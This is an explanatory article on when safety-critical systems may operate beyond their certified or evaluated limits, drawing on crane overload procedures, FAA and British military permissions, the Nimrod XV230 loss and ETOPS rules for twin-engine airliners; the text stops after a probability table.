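# Operating safety-critical systems beyond their certified or evaluated limits: when compensating controls are required and what happens without them

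## What an operating envelope is and how systems come to be used outside it

An operating envelope is the range of conditions, durations, loads and configurations within which an operator may use a system. Examples include the top speed of an airliner, the weather in which a crew may launch a rocket, and the maximum number of months between inspections of a part. A public authority usually approves the envelope of a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill people or do comparable harm, before the system enters service.

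Operators often want to operate a system beyond its approved limits. An airline would save fuel if its twin-engine aircraft could fly a route farther from any airport. A power station would lose less money if it could keep running while mechanics repair a backup pump. The authority may refuse such a request or grant it with conditions. In other cases, nobody asks because nobody has noticed that the system has left its envelope.

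The certified envelope is the range of operating conditions that an authority has formally approved. The evaluated envelope is the range covered by test results or service experience, and it can be wider or narrower than the certified one.

In a hypothetical case, a small factory has an overhead crane, a hoist that travels on beams under the roof, rated for 10 tonnes. The maker tested it once, when it was new, at 12.5 tonnes. The certified envelope therefore ends at 10 tonnes and the evaluated envelope at 12.5, at least for a single lift by a new crane. The manager now wants to use the crane to lower a newly bought 14-tonne press into place.

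### How engineers set the edge

Engineers generally work out what a system can bear, test it up to some point, and then set the limit for daily use below that point. For example, the South Dakota Science and Technology Authority's *Cranes and Hoists Standard* (2026), which covers an underground research laboratory, caps a crane's rated load at 80% of its test load, so a crane tested at 12.5 tonnes can be rated for at most 10 tonnes.

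Airliners also have a margin between their operating and design limits. *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) code for large aeroplanes, requires the maximum operating speed to be far enough below the aircraft's design or demonstrated dive speed that crews are very unlikely to reach the dive speed by accident. At high altitude, US regulations, as published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), require a margin of at least Mach 0.07 (7% of the speed of sound). A manufacturer may use analysis to justify a smaller margin, but not one below Mach 0.05.

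Such a margin is needed because the load may weigh more than its papers state, a jerk at the start of the lift adds force, and the rope has aged since the test. If the press weighed 12 tonnes, it would be tempting to treat the margin as spare capacity because the crane once held more, but the lift would leave very little margin for any of these problems.

The edge of an operating envelope may mark a known danger or only the point where testing stopped. OSHAcademy's training course *821 Cranes and Derricks Safety II* counts collapse from overloading among the most serious hazards of cranes. Many light aircraft, by contrast, carry a placard with a "maximum demonstrated crosswind", for instance 15 knots. Flying's *What Is the Meaning of ‘Demonstrated Crosswind Component’?* explains that this is the strongest crosswind in which test pilots kept adequate control during certification, and that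 it is generally not an operating limit. The real limit is the crosswind at which the pilot runs out of rudder, which the placard does not give. According to *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System* (2025), from Britain's military regulator, the MAA, some limits mark the "boundaries of the evaluated envelope" because exploring further was not worth the cost or the planned role did not require it.

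European regulators restrict airliners to conditions in which they have been tested. An airliner may operate only within the extremes of altitude, temperature and wind at which its manufacturer showed compliance with the airworthiness code. If an aircraft is not certified for certain kinds of icing, EASA requires a limitation that forbids crews to enter those conditions on purpose and requires them to leave all icing conditions if they encounter the uncertified kinds by accident.

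The two kinds of edge look the same in a manual, since each is just a number. Further testing can move an edge that marks the end of testing, but moving one that marks a real weakness takes a stronger part or a different design. The factory does not know which kind it faces. The maker stopped testing at 12.5 tonnes. The brake will slip or a beam will bend at some higher load, and nobody has found out whether 14 tonnes is below it.

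### Four ways of going beyond it

The press is an example of new conditions, where the same machine does the same job but under a load, temperature, wind or speed outside the approved range. This kind of departure from the envelope is the easiest to notice because there is usually a measurement to compare with the limit.

Longer duration or service life is harder to notice. DOE (2007), a since-replaced US Department of Energy hoisting standard, called for a complete inspection by a qualified inspector once a year for hoists in normal service, twice a year in heavy service and every quarter in severe service. If the factory adds a night shift but keeps its yearly inspection, every lift still stays under 10 tonnes and looks like the one before it, but the crane now wears too fast for that schedule.

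A third way to end up outside the envelope is to keep operating with missing or failed equipment. Hoists often have a limit switch, which stops the hook before it hits the machinery above. A crane with a failed switch still lifts normally, and a careful operator may never need the switch. Regulators do not always let operators rely on care alone. OSHA's *Operation*, the American workplace safety agency's rule on running construction cranes, requires an operator whose load charts exist only on a screen to stop work or shut down safely if the screen fails, and to wait until the charts are available again.

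Finally, a system may be put to a new use. If the manager has the crane hoist two electricians in a basket to repair a roof light, the load is perhaps 300 kilograms, a small fraction of the rating, but a slipping brake could now injure or kill them. The South Dakota Science and Technology Authority classes any hoisting of people from an overhead crane as a "critical lift", which needs its own lift plan and a permit.

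These routes can combine, and any of them can take a system outside its envelope without anyone deciding that it should. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different patient mix, such as military veterans. Cases that were rare in training become common and the error rate rises, even though staff at the second hospital have not broken any limit marked on the system.

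The same study describes a further difficulty. Safety engineers can guarantee safety only while a system stays within its intended domain. For automated driving, this is called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the system was designed. Ideally, a detector would identify when the system had left that domain and stop it from operating. But a detector that relies on machine learning will also make mistakes. The crane operator has a much easier problem, because a load cell can measure the weight of the press.

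### Higher risk and missing evidence

People who operate a system outside its envelope may know that the risk is higher. For example, an engineer may have calculated that with 14 tonnes on the hook, the crane's brake keeps only a small part of its usual reserve. Or they may lack the evidence to tell whether the risk is higher. If the maker never tested the crane above 12.5 tonnes and the drawings of the roof beams have disappeared, any estimate of the risk has to range from "about as safe as usual" to "likely to fail".

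Under the MAA definition of a prohibited operation, the risk may be unacceptable either because it is too high or because too little is known to judge how likely a severe hazard is. These two cases call for different remedies. When engineers know the risk is higher, they need something that lowers it or a good enough reason to accept it, because more study will mostly confirm what they already know. When evidence is missing, the natural remedy is to get some, for example by a trial lift a few centimetres off the floor, and in the meantime to act as if the risk were at the high end of the plausible range.

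Missing evidence is also easier to dismiss, because a short run of successes can feel like proof of safety. Suppose the factory had already lifted 12-tonne loads ten times without trouble. If every lift carries the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of ten clean lifts in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.26. Ten clean lifts therefore cannot exclude a failure rate of one in four at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials put the upper bound at about 3/*n*, so a bound of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 clean lifts. Assuming a constant chance of failure is also generous, since a crane that wears with each overload becomes more likely to fail as the lifts accumulate.

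### Compensating controls

A compensating control is an extra safeguard or restriction that an operator adopts because a normal requirement has not been met, or has not been shown to be met. There are only a few kinds, and most precautions in aviation, nuclear power and computing are versions of them.

| Kind of control | For the 14-tonne lift | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | Lift slowly, straight up and down, with no travel along the beams | The strength of every part |
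| Inspect more often | Examine rope, hook and brake before and after | Weaknesses that leave no visible mark |
| Add a barrier | Fence off the floor around the load | The press and the crane |
| Add monitoring | Put a load cell on the hook and a gauge on the roof beam | Failures too fast for anyone to act on the reading |
| Prepare a fallback | Stack timber under the press as it rises, so that a slip means a short drop | The chance of a slip |
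| Limit the time | Allow one lift, then return to the 10-tonne limit | The risk of that one lift |

The last column matters as much as the others because a control compensates only if it acts on the hazard that the extra operation creates or on the gap in the evidence. If the concern is the brake, a second signaller on the floor does not address it. A fence protects the people outside it whichever part fails. Inspection and monitoring mainly provide information, so they are well suited to filling gaps in the evidence, but they do not strengthen an overloaded beam.

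The DOE standard contained a procedure for a problem close to the factory's. It let users of powered hoists rated at 5 tons or more exceed the rated load for special purposes such as new construction or major repairs. The load could be at most 125% of the rating, and a hoist could make no more than two such lifts in any twelve months. Before each lift, the user had to review the hoist's service history in writing, have a qualified person approve the supporting structure, and arrange a full inspection. A designated person then directed the lift from a prepared plan, and everyone in the area had to know about it. The operator raised the load a short distance, set the brakes, and could continue only if the brakes held.

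That brake test is a stopping condition, meaning an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that ends or narrows the extra operation. It is useful because the people who wrote it down did so when they had no press hanging in front of them and no delivery date to meet.

The hoist had another full inspection after the lift, before it could lift anything else. *Limiting the risk of engineered lifts involving overhead cranes*, a guide from the crane maker Konecranes, warns that an overload can damage ropes, brakes and motor controls, so a hoist may complete the lift but fail later under an ordinary load.

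The 125% cap is also the minimum load at which DOE required manufacturers to test new hoists. A load up to that figure was therefore outside the certified envelope but still inside the evaluated one, and the user could rely mainly on careful procedure. Above it, or for more than two lifts a year, the user also had to consult the manufacturer and obtain approved calculations for the hoist's own parts. A 12-tonne press would have fallen under the simpler procedure, but the 14-tonne press, at 140% of the rating, would also have required the consultation and calculations.

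### What extra operation should cost

American regulators have not agreed that such lifts should happen at all. On construction sites, OSHA forbids employers to operate a crane above its rated capacity, and the rule lists no precautions that would make it acceptable. A flat ban is easy to check and spares the operator an argument with a manager who has a deadline. But it also rules out some lifts that careful people could make safely, and it may push them towards an alternative with its own dangers, such as cutting the press into pieces and moving it by hand.

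Where operation beyond the limit is not banned outright, the central question is whether it requires extra safeguards, and to what standard. A demanding standard is the equivalent level of safety, under which the departure from the rule, together with its compensating controls, must be as safe as compliance would have been. The factory would have to show that the 14-tonne lift, with the timber, the fence and the brake test, is no more dangerous than a routine 10-tonne lift. A looser standard lets a responsible person openly accept a higher risk for a stated need and a limited time. An even looser one requires some precautions, but nobody has to show that they are enough.

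The choice among these depends partly on who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, and partly on the operator's alternatives. A rescue crew trying to free a worker trapped under a 14-tonne slab has a strong case for using the looser standard, while the factory has almost none because it could hire a bigger crane for the day.

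## Permission to fly outside the approved limits: American civil and British military rules

Aviation regulators use both the stricter standard and the looser one, and their rules set out what an operator must do to qualify for each. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, usually allows a departure from its rules only if it does not reduce safety, but it makes exceptions for special flights such as deliveries and trips to a repair base. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has one kind of permission for when engineers lack evidence about an aircraft and another for flights that carry more risk than normal. The British government created the MAA after a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people on board.

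### Designs that miss a requirement

The manufacturer of a new aircraft needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. Federal regulations require the manufacturer to show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and certify compliance in writing (GPO, 2014). Some good designs cannot satisfy every requirement as written, often because regulators wrote the requirements with older aircraft in mind. Section 21.21(b)(1) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations therefore allows the FAA to approve a design that does not meet an airworthiness provision if other factors compensate and provide an equivalent level of safety.

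An airliner might have an emergency exit that is a few centimetres narrower than the rules require but has a door that opens faster. The manufacturer could run timed evacuations with this exit and with a standard one. If as many people got out in the same time, it would have a good case that the faster door makes up for the narrower exit. Better brakes would not count, because they don't help passengers get out through a narrow exit.

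The FAA has applied the same principle to designs already in service. After fuel vapour exploded in the centre tank of a Boeing 747 near New York in 1996, the FAA ordered manufacturers to re-examine their fuel tanks for anything that could ignite the vapour. The order did not at first allow manufacturers to show compliance through equivalent solutions. The FAA's *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002) added that option.

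### Exemptions

An operator or manufacturer can also ask the FAA for an exemption from a rule, under part 11 of the same code. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, the request must identify the exact section, the extent of the relief and the reason for it. The petitioner must explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, and either why it would not adversely affect safety or how it would provide at least the same level of safety as the rule. The request includes a summary that the FAA can publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

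Which of the two versions of the safety argument fits depends on whether the petitioner's operation has the hazard that the rule guards against. If it doesn't, there is nothing to compensate for; otherwise, the petitioner needs some other protection that works as well as the rule.

The petitioner must also show a public benefit, which cannot replace the safety argument. An airline might argue that an exemption would let it serve a remote island, but it would still have to make the safety argument in full. The weakness is that the petitioner supplies the reasons, and the list of required contents does not say how much test data must support them. Much therefore depends on how hard the FAA's engineers question those reasons.

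### Special flight permits

Under sections 21.197 and 21.199, as published in the eCFR, the FAA can issue a special flight permit for an aircraft that does not meet the airworthiness requirements but is "capable of safe flight". An aircraft with a damaged wing tip at an airfield with no mechanic could qualify, even though nothing on board makes up for the damage.

This standard is easier to meet than equivalence because the applicant does not have to show that the flight would be as safe as one in a compliant aircraft. But the FAA grants permits only for a few purposes, which do not include ordinary passenger service: flying to a place of repair or storage, delivering or exporting an aircraft, testing newly built aircraft, showing customers new aircraft that have passed their tests, and escaping danger such as an approaching hurricane.

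The applicant must state the purpose of the flight, the route, the crew needed, every way the aircraft fails to comply, and any restriction the applicant thinks necessary for safety. The FAA can then inspect or test the aircraft, or order the applicant to do so, and can set its own operating limits. Because the applicant describes the fault before takeoff, the restrictions can be tailored to it. A lower maximum speed, for example, would be sensible for an aircraft with a damaged wing tip.

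Airlines with an approved programme can obtain a continuing permit to fly aircraft to a maintenance base. They do not submit a new statement for each flight, so the FAA has to rely on the airline's own checks. This permit is separate from the equipment lists that allow airliners to depart routinely with certain items not working.

The FAA issues a separate certificate, the experimental certificate, for flights meant to gather evidence. To get one for research, a manufacturer must tell the FAA the purpose of the experiment, the estimated time or number of flights, and the areas in which it will fly. The FAA permits more uses as flying experience grows. Before using a new aircraft for sales demonstrations and market surveys, the manufacturer must normally have flown it for at least 50 hours, or 5 hours if it is an altered version of an approved type.

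### An overweight ferry flight

Weight is the clearest case in which the FAA lets an aircraft exceed a certificated limit. Under section 21.197(b), the FAA may authorise take-off above the maximum certificated weight for a flight beyond the aircraft's normal range over water, or over land without adequate landing facilities or suitable fuel. The excess weight is limited to the additional fuel, the equipment that carries it, and the navigation equipment needed for the flight.

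Suppose an owner has sold a single-engine aircraft to a buyer across 1,050 nautical miles of open sea. The aircraft reaches its maximum take-off weight of 1,500 kilograms with a pilot, survival gear and full standard tanks. It cruises at 150 knots and burns 40 kilograms of fuel an hour. The tanks hold 200 kilograms, enough for five hours, or 750 nautical miles. The crossing takes seven hours, and the pilot wants an hour in reserve, so the flight needs 320 kilograms.

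| Item | Excess weight |
|---|---|
| Additional fuel (320 − 200) | 120 kg |
| Temporary tank and pipes | 20 kg |
| Extra navigation equipment | 5 kg |
| Total | 145 kg |

The aircraft would take off at 1,645 kilograms, 9.7% over its limit. If the buyer also wanted a 60-kilogram crate of spare parts, the FAA could not authorise the extra weight under this section, because spare parts are not on the list. If an island halfway across had a good runway and the right fuel for sale, the pilot could land there and would not need the extra tank.

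The regulation contains no percentage cap, so the applicant and the FAA have to work out how much extra weight the aircraft can carry. The FAA's *Special Flight Permits for Operation of Overweight Aircraft* (1969) offers applicants guidance. Some of the added risk is easy to calculate. Stall speed, below which the wing cannot produce enough lift, rises with the square root of weight, so it would be about 5% higher at 1,645 kilograms than at 1,500. A wing designed to carry 3.8 times the aircraft's weight at 1,500 kilograms is designed for only about 3.5 times its weight at 1,645. The take-off run also becomes longer and the climb slower.

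The pilot can deal with several of these by using a long runway, waiting for smooth air and turning gently. None of that helps if the engine fails just after take-off, when the aircraft is at its heaviest. A departure path over water or empty fields would at least protect people on the ground. The excess weight shrinks as the engine burns fuel, and after a little more than three and a half hours the aircraft is back under 1,500 kilograms.

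Even with these precautions, the take-off is probably more dangerous than a normal one. The FAA can still allow it because the delivery has a definite purpose and end, and the pilot, who is most exposed to the risk, has agreed to take it.

### British military aircraft

Armed forces sometimes have stronger reasons than a delivery to accept extra risk, and the MAA has rules for doing so. Almost every British military aircraft in service flies under a Release To Service, a document that defines its permitted configurations and operating envelope. An engineering authority recommends the contents and supplies the evidence, and a separate release authority approves them. Regulatory Article 1300 makes these limits definitive in all conditions, from peacetime training to operations, so anyone who wants to exceed them needs a special clearance, even in wartime.

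There are two such clearances, separated by the Design Safety Target, the level of risk to life that the aircraft's design is supposed to meet. The current version of the article, Issue 9, appeared on 28 November 2025, according to the government's page for *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014). The Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment* classed the revision as minor. The Authority's *Regulatory Article 1300* (Issue 8, 2023) and the July 2025 consultation draft of Issue 9 set the same conditions for the two clearances.

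A Clearance with Limited Evidence covers cases in which engineers lack a fully substantiated safety assessment but judge, on the balance of the available evidence, that the aircraft stays within its target. The clearance must be reviewed at least every 12 months. It normally lasts no more than five years, by which time the MAA expects engineers to have found the missing evidence. If they have not, they must follow a separate MAA procedure and bring the case before the aircraft's safety working group.

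This has to be a judgement because flying alone could hardly prove that the risk is low enough. If the target were one fatal technical failure per million flying hours, the rule of thumb from the crane example would call for about three million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 400 hours a year, would need 150 years. Engineers have to rely mostly on calculations, tests of parts and experience with similar equipment, and they can be wrong about any of these.

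The MAA limits the damage from poor judgement in a few ways. Engineers should not use the clearance to get around unfinished certification. In unusual cases the clearance can cover a whole aircraft, but only if the Secretary of State for Defence approves. For a single device, the release document can permit "switch-on only", so crews may turn the device on in flight but must not rely on it. As long as crews ignore its display, no decision depends on equipment whose accuracy nobody has shown.

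An Operational Emergency Clearance is for flights whose risk is likely to exceed the target. Crews may fly under one only in the face of actual or potential enemy action, in other life-threatening emergencies, in training for these, or in trials and other work to evaluate options for contingency plans. The release authority approves the clearance, but it takes effect only when an Operating Duty Holder, a senior officer personally responsible for the risk to life, enables it for a given activity and a defined period. That officer must name the operation or trial or, if there is none, explain the military need. The clearance also needs a safety analysis and a review at least every 12 months, and the officer must put guidance on the risk into the crews' flying orders.

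Suppose a helicopter squadron wants to fit armour that would take its aircraft over their maximum weight by about the same percentage as on the ferry flight. If calculations put the risk within the target but some strength tests are unfinished, the squadron can ask for a Clearance with Limited Evidence. If the calculations show that a helicopter could no longer stay in the air after losing one engine, and that the risk is above the target, it would need an Operational Emergency Clearance. A senior officer would then have to decide that the protection against enemy fire was worth the added danger.

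Training is the easiest part of this to abuse. Crews need to practise with the armour before they fly into combat, but a clearance that covers training brings a wartime level of risk into peacetime flying. Having to state a purpose and a period gives the officer some reason to limit that flying to what the crews need.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod MR2 was a four-engine patrol aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in flight from a tanker aircraft and turned towards its patrol area over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after the refuelling. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressurised hull and the cabin lost pressure. The crew put on oxygen masks,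 turned towards Kandahar, declared an emergency and began to descend, but the aircraft did not reach the airfield.

Investigators had little time at the crash site because enemy forces were nearby. They took photographs and recovered recording equipment, but most of the wreckage later disappeared, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to look into the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

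Haddon-Cave traced the fire to changes made over about twenty years. In the original Nimrod, a duct that carried very hot air from the engines ran close to parts of the fuel system. Engineers later connected a cooling unit to the duct, which kept it hot for more of each flight. In 1982, during the Falklands War, the RAF urgently needed Nimrods that could refuel in the air, and the manufacturer fitted the equipment within weeks. A permanent version followed in about 1989. On XV230, fuel either overflowed during refuelling or leaked from a joint, and it caught fire when it reached the duct. The crew had no way to fight a fire in that part of the aircraft.

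The Ministry of Defence had a chance to find the problem a few years before the accident, when it had a safety case drawn up for the Nimrod. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced it with the ministry's own Nimrod team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He also found that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and so treated the work as paperwork. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that he concluded the accident was avoidable.

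The crew of XV230 had not broken a limit. The RAF had authorised Nimrods to refuel in the air, so the flight was inside the certified envelope. But nobody had properly examined what would happen if fuel escaped near the hot duct, so in that respect the flight went beyond what had been evaluated. The approval and the long service record both made the aircraft seem better understood than it was.

Under the present rules, the hurried installation of 1982 would probably have needed one of the two special clearances. The clearance would have been reviewed every year, and a Clearance with Limited Evidence would normally have expired in 1987. Engineers would then have had to produce a full safety assessment or justify not having one. This might have saved the aircraft, but an expiry date can only prompt another review, and reviewers can miss a hazard. The team that wrote the Nimrod's safety case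 examined its hazards and missed the one that led to the aircraft's loss.

Haddon-Cave therefore wanted to change who checks aircraft safety, as well as when they check it. He recommended an independent regulator, clearer personal responsibility for airworthiness, and shorter safety cases written for the people who would use them. On 17 December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament how the government would respond. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists among his main points the creation of a military aviation authority (MAA) and changes to the management of airworthiness and to the ministry's relationship with industry. The MAA began work in April 2010. Its staff now audit the evidence for each new type of aircraft, separately from the engineers who recommend the release and the authority that approves it.

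### What each permission costs

| Permission | Safety standard | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent safety finding | As safe as compliance | Other features that make up for the missed provision |
| Exemption | No loss of safety | A public benefit and a safety argument |
| Special flight permit | Capable of safe flight | An approved purpose, a list of faults and any necessary restrictions |
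| Clearance with Limited Evidence | Judged to be within the normal target | Yearly reviews and, normally, full evidence within five years |
| Operational Emergency Clearance | Risk likely to be above the target | A military or emergency need, a senior officer's acceptance and a defined period |

Of the five permissions, only the equivalent safety finding and the exemption require safety equal to that under the normal rules. The Clearance with Limited Evidence keeps the normal safety target but accepts weaker proof that the aircraft meets it. The Operational Emergency Clearance is the only one that explicitly allows a risk above the normal target. A special flight permit can have a similar effect, as with the overweight ferry flight, but the regulation does not require anyone to state how much risk the flight adds or to accept that risk explicitly.

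The weaker the safety standard, the narrower the permission tends to be. An aircraft design with an equivalent safety finding can carry passengers for decades, because in principle it is as safe as one that meets the rule. A special flight permit usually covers a single trip, and both British clearances come up for review within a year. The people at risk also differ in how well they can judge the risk or refuse it. Airline passengers cannot inspect the aircraft or judge the argument for an exemption, whereas a ferry pilot can refuse the job. Military crews are somewhere in between, because the MAA requires that their orders tell them about the added risk, but they may not be free to decline it. That is a good reason to make a senior officer answer for the decision.

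## Twin-engine airliners far from an airport: a limit extended in steps

Most of the permissions described so far cover a single trip or a few years of flying. Airlines with twin-engine aircraft wanted to carry passengers across oceans every day, on routes that American rules had closed to twins since 1953. The FAA opened these routes in stages, and at most stages it asked for more evidence or more precautions than before.

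The rule limits diversion time, which is the flying time to the nearest adequate airport with one engine out. Regulators calculate it for still air and a fixed speed, so it effectively limits distance. Airlines and regulators call flights beyond the basic limit ETOPS, which first stood for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes and now stands for extended operations, because parts of the rules also cover aircraft with three or four engines.

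### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit to 1936, when airlines flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. In 1953 regulators limited aircraft with two or three engines to routes within 60 minutes of an airport, and in 1964 they exempted those with three. Engines of the time were too unreliable for a crew that had lost one to count on the other for long.

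The 60-minute rule allowed exceptions with the FAA's permission. The FAA granted every extension this way until 2007, when it wrote the conditions into its regulations.

| Year | Diversion limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | No special approval |
| 1977 | 75 minutes, Caribbean only | A safety evaluation of the area, the aircraft and the airline |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 250,000 engine-hours of service, fixes for known engine problems, and a year's experience at the airline |
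| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and a year of flying at 120 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, North Pacific only | An existing 180-minute approval, and weather or airport conditions that rule out a 180-minute route |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 minutes, mostly in named regions | At most 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, satellite voice links and a plan for stranded passengers |

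The 1985 step was meant to allow flights from the United States to Europe. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the agency approved aircraft between 1985 and 1989 without a numerical standard for engine reliability. Its engineers reviewed the engine problems that had occurred in service and required a fix for each. At the end of 1988 they added a target rate. Some airlines objected to the constant compulsory upgrades, and in 1990 the FAA decided to order further changes only if an engine missed its target or some other unsafe condition arose. The FAA could use the target to notice problems across a fleet, but airlines could also stop improving engines that met it.

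For each extension, the FAA had to find that current levels of safety would continue, a standard close to the equivalent level of safety. European authorities thought this required the stricter rate of 0.01 for the 207-minute flights. The FAA (2007) refused because it considered these basically 180-minute flights that used the extra 27 minutes only when nearer airports were unavailable.

The FAA also tied most approvals beyond 180 minutes to particular regions. It wanted airlines to keep diversions as short as possible, and it did not want to create another reason to close remote airports. The American military had already abandoned diversion airports on Wake Island and at Adak in the Aleutians.

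### Two approvals

Before an airline can fly these routes, the FAA must approve the aircraft and then the airline. The aircraft approval covers an airplane-engine combination, meaning one model of aircraft with one model of engine. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft's systems would last through a long diversion. For example, the aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power. If one of these is the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine in the tail, it must be able to start after hours in the cold at high altitude.

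The manufacturer also has to show a good service record, measured by the in-flight shutdown rate. This is the number of times an engine stopped in flight, for any reason, per 1,000 hours of engine running. An eight-hour flight by a twin adds 16 engine-hours. The FAA's *Appendix K to Part 25*, in the version current at the end of August 2026, still contains the three thresholds:

- For up to 120 minutes, the world fleet's rate over the past 12 months must be 0.05 or less. If it is above 0.02, the manufacturer must list corrective actions that would bring it down to 0.02.
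- For up to 180 minutes, the rate must be 0.02 or less.
- Beyond 180 minutes, it must be 0.01 or less.

The world fleet must normally have run for at least 250,000 engine-hours, which is about enough to tell a good engine from a mediocre one. In that time, engineers would expect five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, and twelve or thirteen at a rate of 0.05. If shutdowns occur at random, an engine with a true rate of 0.05 has only about a 1.5% chance of having five or fewer shutdowns.

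The FAA may accept fewer hours if the manufacturer offers compensating factors, such as experience with the engine on another aircraft. A significant part of the experience must still come from the aircraft under review, since an engine can behave differently on a new wing with new controls.

The airline needs its own approval because poor maintenance can ruin a reliable engine. In the standard route, it flies the airframe-engine combination for a year before it gets approval for 120 minutes, then for another year at that limit before it gets approval for 180. The FAA can shorten these periods for an airline that shows its competence in other ways, and in 2008 it said that it had granted most recent approvals on that basis. The airline must also complete at least one validation flight.

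If an airline's engine shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds 0.05, 0.03 or 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, depending on how far from an airport it may fly, it must look for a common cause and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA does not withdraw an approval because of the rate alone, since a single shutdown can sharply raise a small fleet's rate. A fleet of 100 twins flying ten hours a day accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying under 0.01. A fleet of ten accumulates 73,000, so one shutdown puts it at 0.014 for a whole year. If the FAA finds that the airline's own practices are to blame, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval.

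### Precluding a diversion and protecting it

The FAA sums up the purpose of the controls as "preclude and protect". Airlines should prevent failures that force a diversion and make sure that any crew that still has to divert can land safely.

Much of the prevention consists of monitoring the engines. The FAA recommends that airlines analyse engine data at least every five days. Airlines look for wear and check that each engine could still power the aircraft alone for hours without exceeding its temperature or rotor speed limits. They also track oil consumption, because a sudden rise may mean a leak.

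Another control guards against a mechanic making the same mistake on both engines. Airlines should avoid scheduling the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they cannot, a different qualified person should work on each engine, or a second qualified person should directly supervise the one who does both. The airline must then verify the work before the aircraft goes beyond the 60-minute limit. In some cases the crew can do this early in a passenger flight, while airports are still close.

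This protection has gaps. The FAA does not count topping up the oil as maintenance, so it encourages but does not require airlines to use separate people for it, even though it knows that servicing mistakes have led to engine shutdowns. Some mistakes also take a long time to show. In December 1999, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 lost oil from both engines hours into a flight, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

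To protect a diversion, the airline has to plan for several emergencies:

- **Fire in the cargo hold.** Crews release a gas that holds the fire down but may not put it out. For routes of up to 180 minutes, the system must last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes, so a 180-minute diversion needs 195 minutes of suppression.
- **Fuel.** The airline must work out the fuel needed from the worst point on the route in three cases: an engine failure, a loss of cabin pressure, and both together. It loads enough for the worst of them. Loss of pressure matters because the crew must descend to air that people can breathe, where jet engines burn more fuel per mile. The airline then adds fuel for wind errors, icing, 15 minutes of circling and a landing.
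- **The diversion airport.** Dispatchers may count an airport only if its forecast weather is better than the normal minimum for landing and it has rescue and firefighting services. Some routes have just one usable airport within range.

These controls make sense whatever the number of engines. Boeing calculated that a modern four-engine airliner on a 16-hour flight with normal fuel reserves could reach neither end of its route if it lost cabin pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours after take-off. No rule required operators of larger aircraft to carry fuel for this case until the FAA added one in 2007.

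The fire rule is more disputable. Beyond 180 minutes, airlines may calculate fire suppression time at the faster speed of an aircraft with both engines running, because the FAA treats a cargo fire and an engine failure as separate events that would almost never coincide. Defense Daily objected that an engine that bursts can throw hot metal into the hold and cause both. The task force that drafted the rules had considered this and replied that the metal would also pierce the lining of the hold, letting the suppression gas leak out, so a longer-lasting supply could not be relied on to help. That is a fair reason not to require more gas, but it leaves no control for a cargo fire started by a burst engine.

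### The chance of losing both engines

The thresholds are based on an estimate of the chance that both engines stop in flight. Suppose the engines fail independently, with *r* shutdowns per engine-hour. A flight lasts *T* hours, and after a first shutdown the crew needs *D* hours to reach an airport. Either engine can stop first, so the chance of a first shutdown is about 2*Tr*. The chance that the other engine then stops before landing is about *Dr*, so the chance of losing both is about 2*TDr*².

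At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down during an eight-hour flight is 16 × 0.00002, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The chance that the other engine shuts down during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, or about one flight in 52 million.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion | Chance of losing both engines, per eight-hour flight |
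|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.05 | 3 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.02 | 2 hours | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 3 hours | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01 | 5½ hours | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

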